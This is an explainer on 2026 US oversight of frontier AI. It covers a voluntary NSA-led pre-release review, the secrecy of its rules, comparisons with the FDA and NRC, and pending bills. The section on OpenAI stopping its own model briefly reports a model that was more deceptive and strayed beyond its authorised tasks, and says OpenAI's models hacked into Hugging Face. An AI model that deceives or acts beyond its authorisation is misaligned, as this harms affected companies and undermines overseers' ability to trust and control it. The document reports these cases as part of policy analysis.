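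The draft order was much weaker than Hassett's comparison suggested. It would have given the government access to the most capable models for 90 days before launch, but companies could decline to take part, and one clause ruled out mandatory licensing. Trump planned to sign it on May 21 in front of AI executives. He called off the ceremony that day, telling reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as Fortune (2026) reported. In the preceding hours, he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, whose companies the government might have asked to submit models, and to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser.

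On June 2 Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. Sacks had got the window cut to 30 days, and the review stayed voluntary although some officials wanted to make it mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a process with four parts:

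1. Security agencies and the Treasury develop a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and other advanced cyber tasks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. The developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners".
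4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences.

The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order says nothing in this process authorises a mandatory licence, and it creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

### What happens during a review

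The White House finished the detailed rules at the start of August and went through them with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and several smaller companies on August 4, but did not publish them. According to people familiar with the rules, they cover closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but define neither term clearly (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). During a review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and a detailed log of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, so no single office is responsible for the result.

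Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The government learns more about what customers will get by testing a late version, but the developer then has less time to fix a serious problem. Drug companies avoid this tradeoff because the FDA can comment on their trial plans years before it sees the final application.

The order is about cyberattacks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a shift from AI safety, which includes making models act in line with human values, to protecting computer systems. The unpublished rules may also cover other national security risks, but a model that often deceived its users and was mediocre at hacking would not obviously qualify for review.

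The government publishes very little about these reviews. The tests and thresholds are classified. The rules are not, according to The Next Web, but the White House had not released them as of September 10 (CBS News (2026), *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold them "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology with secret, voluntary rules (Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

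Some of the secrecy makes sense. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn which abilities to look for. The NRC also keeps secret the details of the attackers that a nuclear plant must be able to resist, but it publishes what an applicant must submit, who decides and what happens after a failure. The White House could publish the same information without revealing its test questions.

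CAISI used to publish some of its findings, including its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models. The administration blocked it from publishing them in June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. By then the White House had removed CAISI's new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started, and Commerce had deleted the announcement of the May testing agreements from its website. Republican Senator Ted Budd called for CAISI to resume publishing its research (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and in August a Democratic congressman, Khanna (2026), asked Commerce to explain why officials had blocked the reports.

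This leaves other governments with less American evidence than they had in 2025, since their regulators cannot rely on assessments they never see. The US government could share results privately with allies, but in August it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

The order does not specify what should happen if a model does badly. In practice, officials have negotiated with the developer or used other powers, such as the June export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before it released GPT-5.6 in July, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Both companies thought the government's actions were excessive for the problems it had identified.

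If OpenAI changes a model to satisfy the White House and sells the same version everywhere, customers outside the United States get the changes too. Görgen, who advises Brazil's trade ministry, complains that American standards will reach people in São Paulo, Mumbai and Lagos whom nobody consulted. The same is true of many FDA standards, but a Brazilian drug regulator can at least read the FDA's rules and decide whether they suit Brazil.

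### Compared with the FDA and the NRC

| | FDA | NRC | White House review of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | An act of Congress forbids selling a new drug without approval | An act of Congress forbids running a reactor without a licence | An executive order invites companies to take part |
| Published standards | Regulations and guidance | Regulations and guidance, with some security details secret | Classified tests and unpublished rules |
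| Reasons given | Reviews of approved drugs and, since 2025, many rejection letters | Written safety evaluations | No duty to publish any |
| Appeal | Hearing, then federal court | Hearing, then federal court; people living near a plant can also object | None in the order |
| Independence from the president | Limited, because the president can remove the commissioner | Greater on paper, with fixed terms and a limit on members from one party | None, because White House officials take part |

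Appeals are the weakest part of the AI review. A drug company can challenge a refusal in court, where judges will review the evidence and the FDA's reasons, but an AI developer that disagrees with the NSA's classification cannot. If Commerce then imposes export controls, the developer has little more protection, because the export control statute exempts most of the department's decisions from ordinary court review.

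The contrast is smaller on independence. Görgen argues that the FDA does not drop an approval system because it might inconvenience drug companies, whereas Trump postponed his order an hour before he was due to sign it. But the FDA belongs to a department whose head the president can fire at will, and Trump fired an NRC commissioner in 2025 despite the legal limits on doing so. Drug companies are protected mostly by procedure, because a commissioner who rejected a drug to please the president would still have to give scientific reasons that could survive in court.

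The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises an arrangement in which the NSA helps set the threshold for a covered model and its director decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that research centres under contract to the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres would not depend on AI developers for money because their contracts restrict outside work.

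The FDA and the NRC also write standards and apply them. Doing both is riskier at the NSA because outsiders can see neither the standard nor the decision. If the NSA set its threshold too high and missed a dangerous model, nobody outside the government could point out the error until someone misused the model.

### Is an informal veto worse than a licence?

The Cato Institute calls the American arrangement a "licensing system in disguise". It dislikes FDA-style approval, which it expects to lead to political favouritism and control by the largest companies. But it argues that a formal regulator at least has to tie its decisions to specific risks, explain them and accept oversight by Congress. Under the present system, a company negotiates in private, without knowing what would make its model acceptable, and officials can punish it with powers meant for something else. Cato wants Congress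 to pass a narrow law that covers only significant risks and limits what officials can do.

A voluntary review can put a lot of pressure on a company if refusing is risky. Suppose a 30-day delay would cost a developer $50 million, and a sudden shutdown after release would cost it $400 million. If a review cut the chance of a shutdown from 20% to 5%, it would save the developer $60 million on average (0.15 × $400 million), so taking part would be worth the delay. If it cut the chance only to 10%, the average saving would be $40 million, and the developer would do better to refuse. These numbers are invented, and a real developer would have to guess how much a review would protect it because it doesn't know the standard.

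Cato's claim that companies that refuse face retaliation rests largely on what happened to Anthropic, which the company and the administration describe differently. An administration official said Anthropic had ignored a request to pause its release. According to Cato, Anthropic said it had worked with officials on tests and they had assured it the model was safe. If Anthropic is right, cooperating did not protect it, and under either account other developers now know what the government is willing to do.

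The administration says it prefers cooperation to regulation. The order promises not to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation", and Vice President JD Vance made a similar case in September, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Sacks has argued that restrictions help China. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong new model, Kimi K3, in July, he blamed America for "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. That explanation for Kimi K3 is hard to believe, because the model must have taken months to develop and the controls on Fable had lasted 18 days.

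An informal system has the advantage of speed. Officials restored access to Fable in less than three weeks, while a drug company could wait much longer for a formal hearing. But Cato's main complaint is unpredictability, which a promise to cooperate does not fix. The White House could keep the review voluntary and still tell companies what it expects.

### OpenAI stops its own model

The clearest refusal to release a model in 2026 came from its developer, OpenAI. The company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after it fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI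 released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

A government review that concentrated on hacking might have missed this problem. OpenAI was in a better position to find it because it had the model for longer and could compare it with earlier versions. The decision also shows that a developer will sometimes give up a planned release without a regulator's order. But OpenAI made the decision only months after confirming that its models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and while Congress was discussing new laws, so the company might be less strict when fewer people are watching.

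OpenAI also wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. It can lower that standard, and its competitors can set lower ones. Drug companies abandon most candidate drugs before applying to the FDA, but they do so knowing that the agency will examine whatever they submit.

The White House has since tried to build on this kind of self-control. On September 29, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, and technology companies signed a separate accord with the administration (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, started work in October and told developers to report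 incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

On December 3 the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, and control standards and reviews by company boards are due in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors could spot problems that a company's own staff had missed or played down. But the accord is nonbinding (*Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, Political Wire, 2026), so a company could ignore its auditor without breaking the law.

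### What could replace it

Several proposals in Congress would give the government a legal veto over AI models. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three of them as they stood on December 4. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes a plan for an independent watchdog, which the administration was still discussing in July.

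| Proposal | Does release need approval? | Who tests | Who can block a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | No; it sets no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Yes, for advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government, by refusing approval |
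| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft by three representatives) | Models must meet government standards | Government evaluators working inside companies | The commerce secretary |
| Independent watchdog (administration plan, July) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided; the watchdog would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) |

The MONITOR Act resembles the 1962 drug law because a company would need explicit approval before releasing a model. The FRONTIER Act is closer to the 1938 law because a company could release a model unless officials acted to stop it. If officials were short of staff, delays would hold back safe models under the MONITOR Act and allow the release of dangerous ones under the FRONTIER Act.

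Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with members of both parties. The original version set duties, including independent audits and incident reports, according to the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). It would also have overridden new state laws on those subjects, according to Policy Gradients. The revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

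The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Evaluators would test a model before a company used it internally, which could catch dangers that a review just before release would miss. The regulator could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' abilities grow. It could also require human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. The draft has one Republican backer. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the act in March 2027, those measures would apply from September 2028, by which time developers would probably have replaced today's models.

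The watchdog would report to the SEC, as FINRA, the stockbrokers' body, does. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, and in July Wiles was reviewing it. It was unclear who would pay for the watchdog. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar proposal, in which independent technical experts would review models and the industry would pay for their salaries and computing power. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Musk all praised it. Industry money would help a watchdog compete with AI companies for experts, but would also make the watchdog dependent on the firms it reviewed. If the watchdog closely copied FINRA, companies could at least appeal its decisions, since a broker can take FINRA's disciplinary decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

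In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill, which would require developers to design models with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and its developer could challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026). Unlike the three bills in the table, this one would override state AI laws. An older bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would make reviews by the Energy Department mandatory (Roll Call, 2026).

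Any bill not passed by the time this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Sponsors will have to start again in a Congress controlled by Democrats, and will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

### Foreign developers and open weights

Hashim and colleagues do not discuss how the three bills would treat foreign developers, foreign tests or open-weight models, and Claims Journal's account of the watchdog plan does not settle these questions either. The structure of each proposal suggests how easily it could handle each of them.

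A licence like MONITOR's could work as the FDA's does and apply to anyone who sells access to an advanced model in the United States. A Chinese company would then have to apply or give up its American customers. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would need to work inside the developer, which China would probably not allow. The watchdog could cover foreign developers if Congress required them to join before selling in the United States, as it requires most stockbrokers to join theirs.

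Foreign tests would fit most easily into the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, because both already rely on testers outside the government. Congress could let a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute qualify as a tester, much as the FDA accepts a well-run trial from a hospital in Seoul. The watchdog could also use foreign tests if its experts were free to accept outside results. The SAFE AI Act depends on the government's own evaluators, so a British test would more naturally supplement their work than replace it.

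The White House's rules exclude open models and state that nothing in them restricts such models after release. A company can therefore skip the review by publishing its model's weights, even though it could never recall them. If a company instead keeps its model on its own servers, where it can correct mistakes at any time, the White House asks it to wait up to 30 days. If the aim is to prevent irreversible harm, open models need the review more. The administration may have wanted to avoid slowing American open models while Chinese ones spread.

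Congress could require American developers to get approval before publishing a model's weights. That would not stop Americans from downloading an unapproved Chinese model, although a law could forbid American cloud companies from hosting it.
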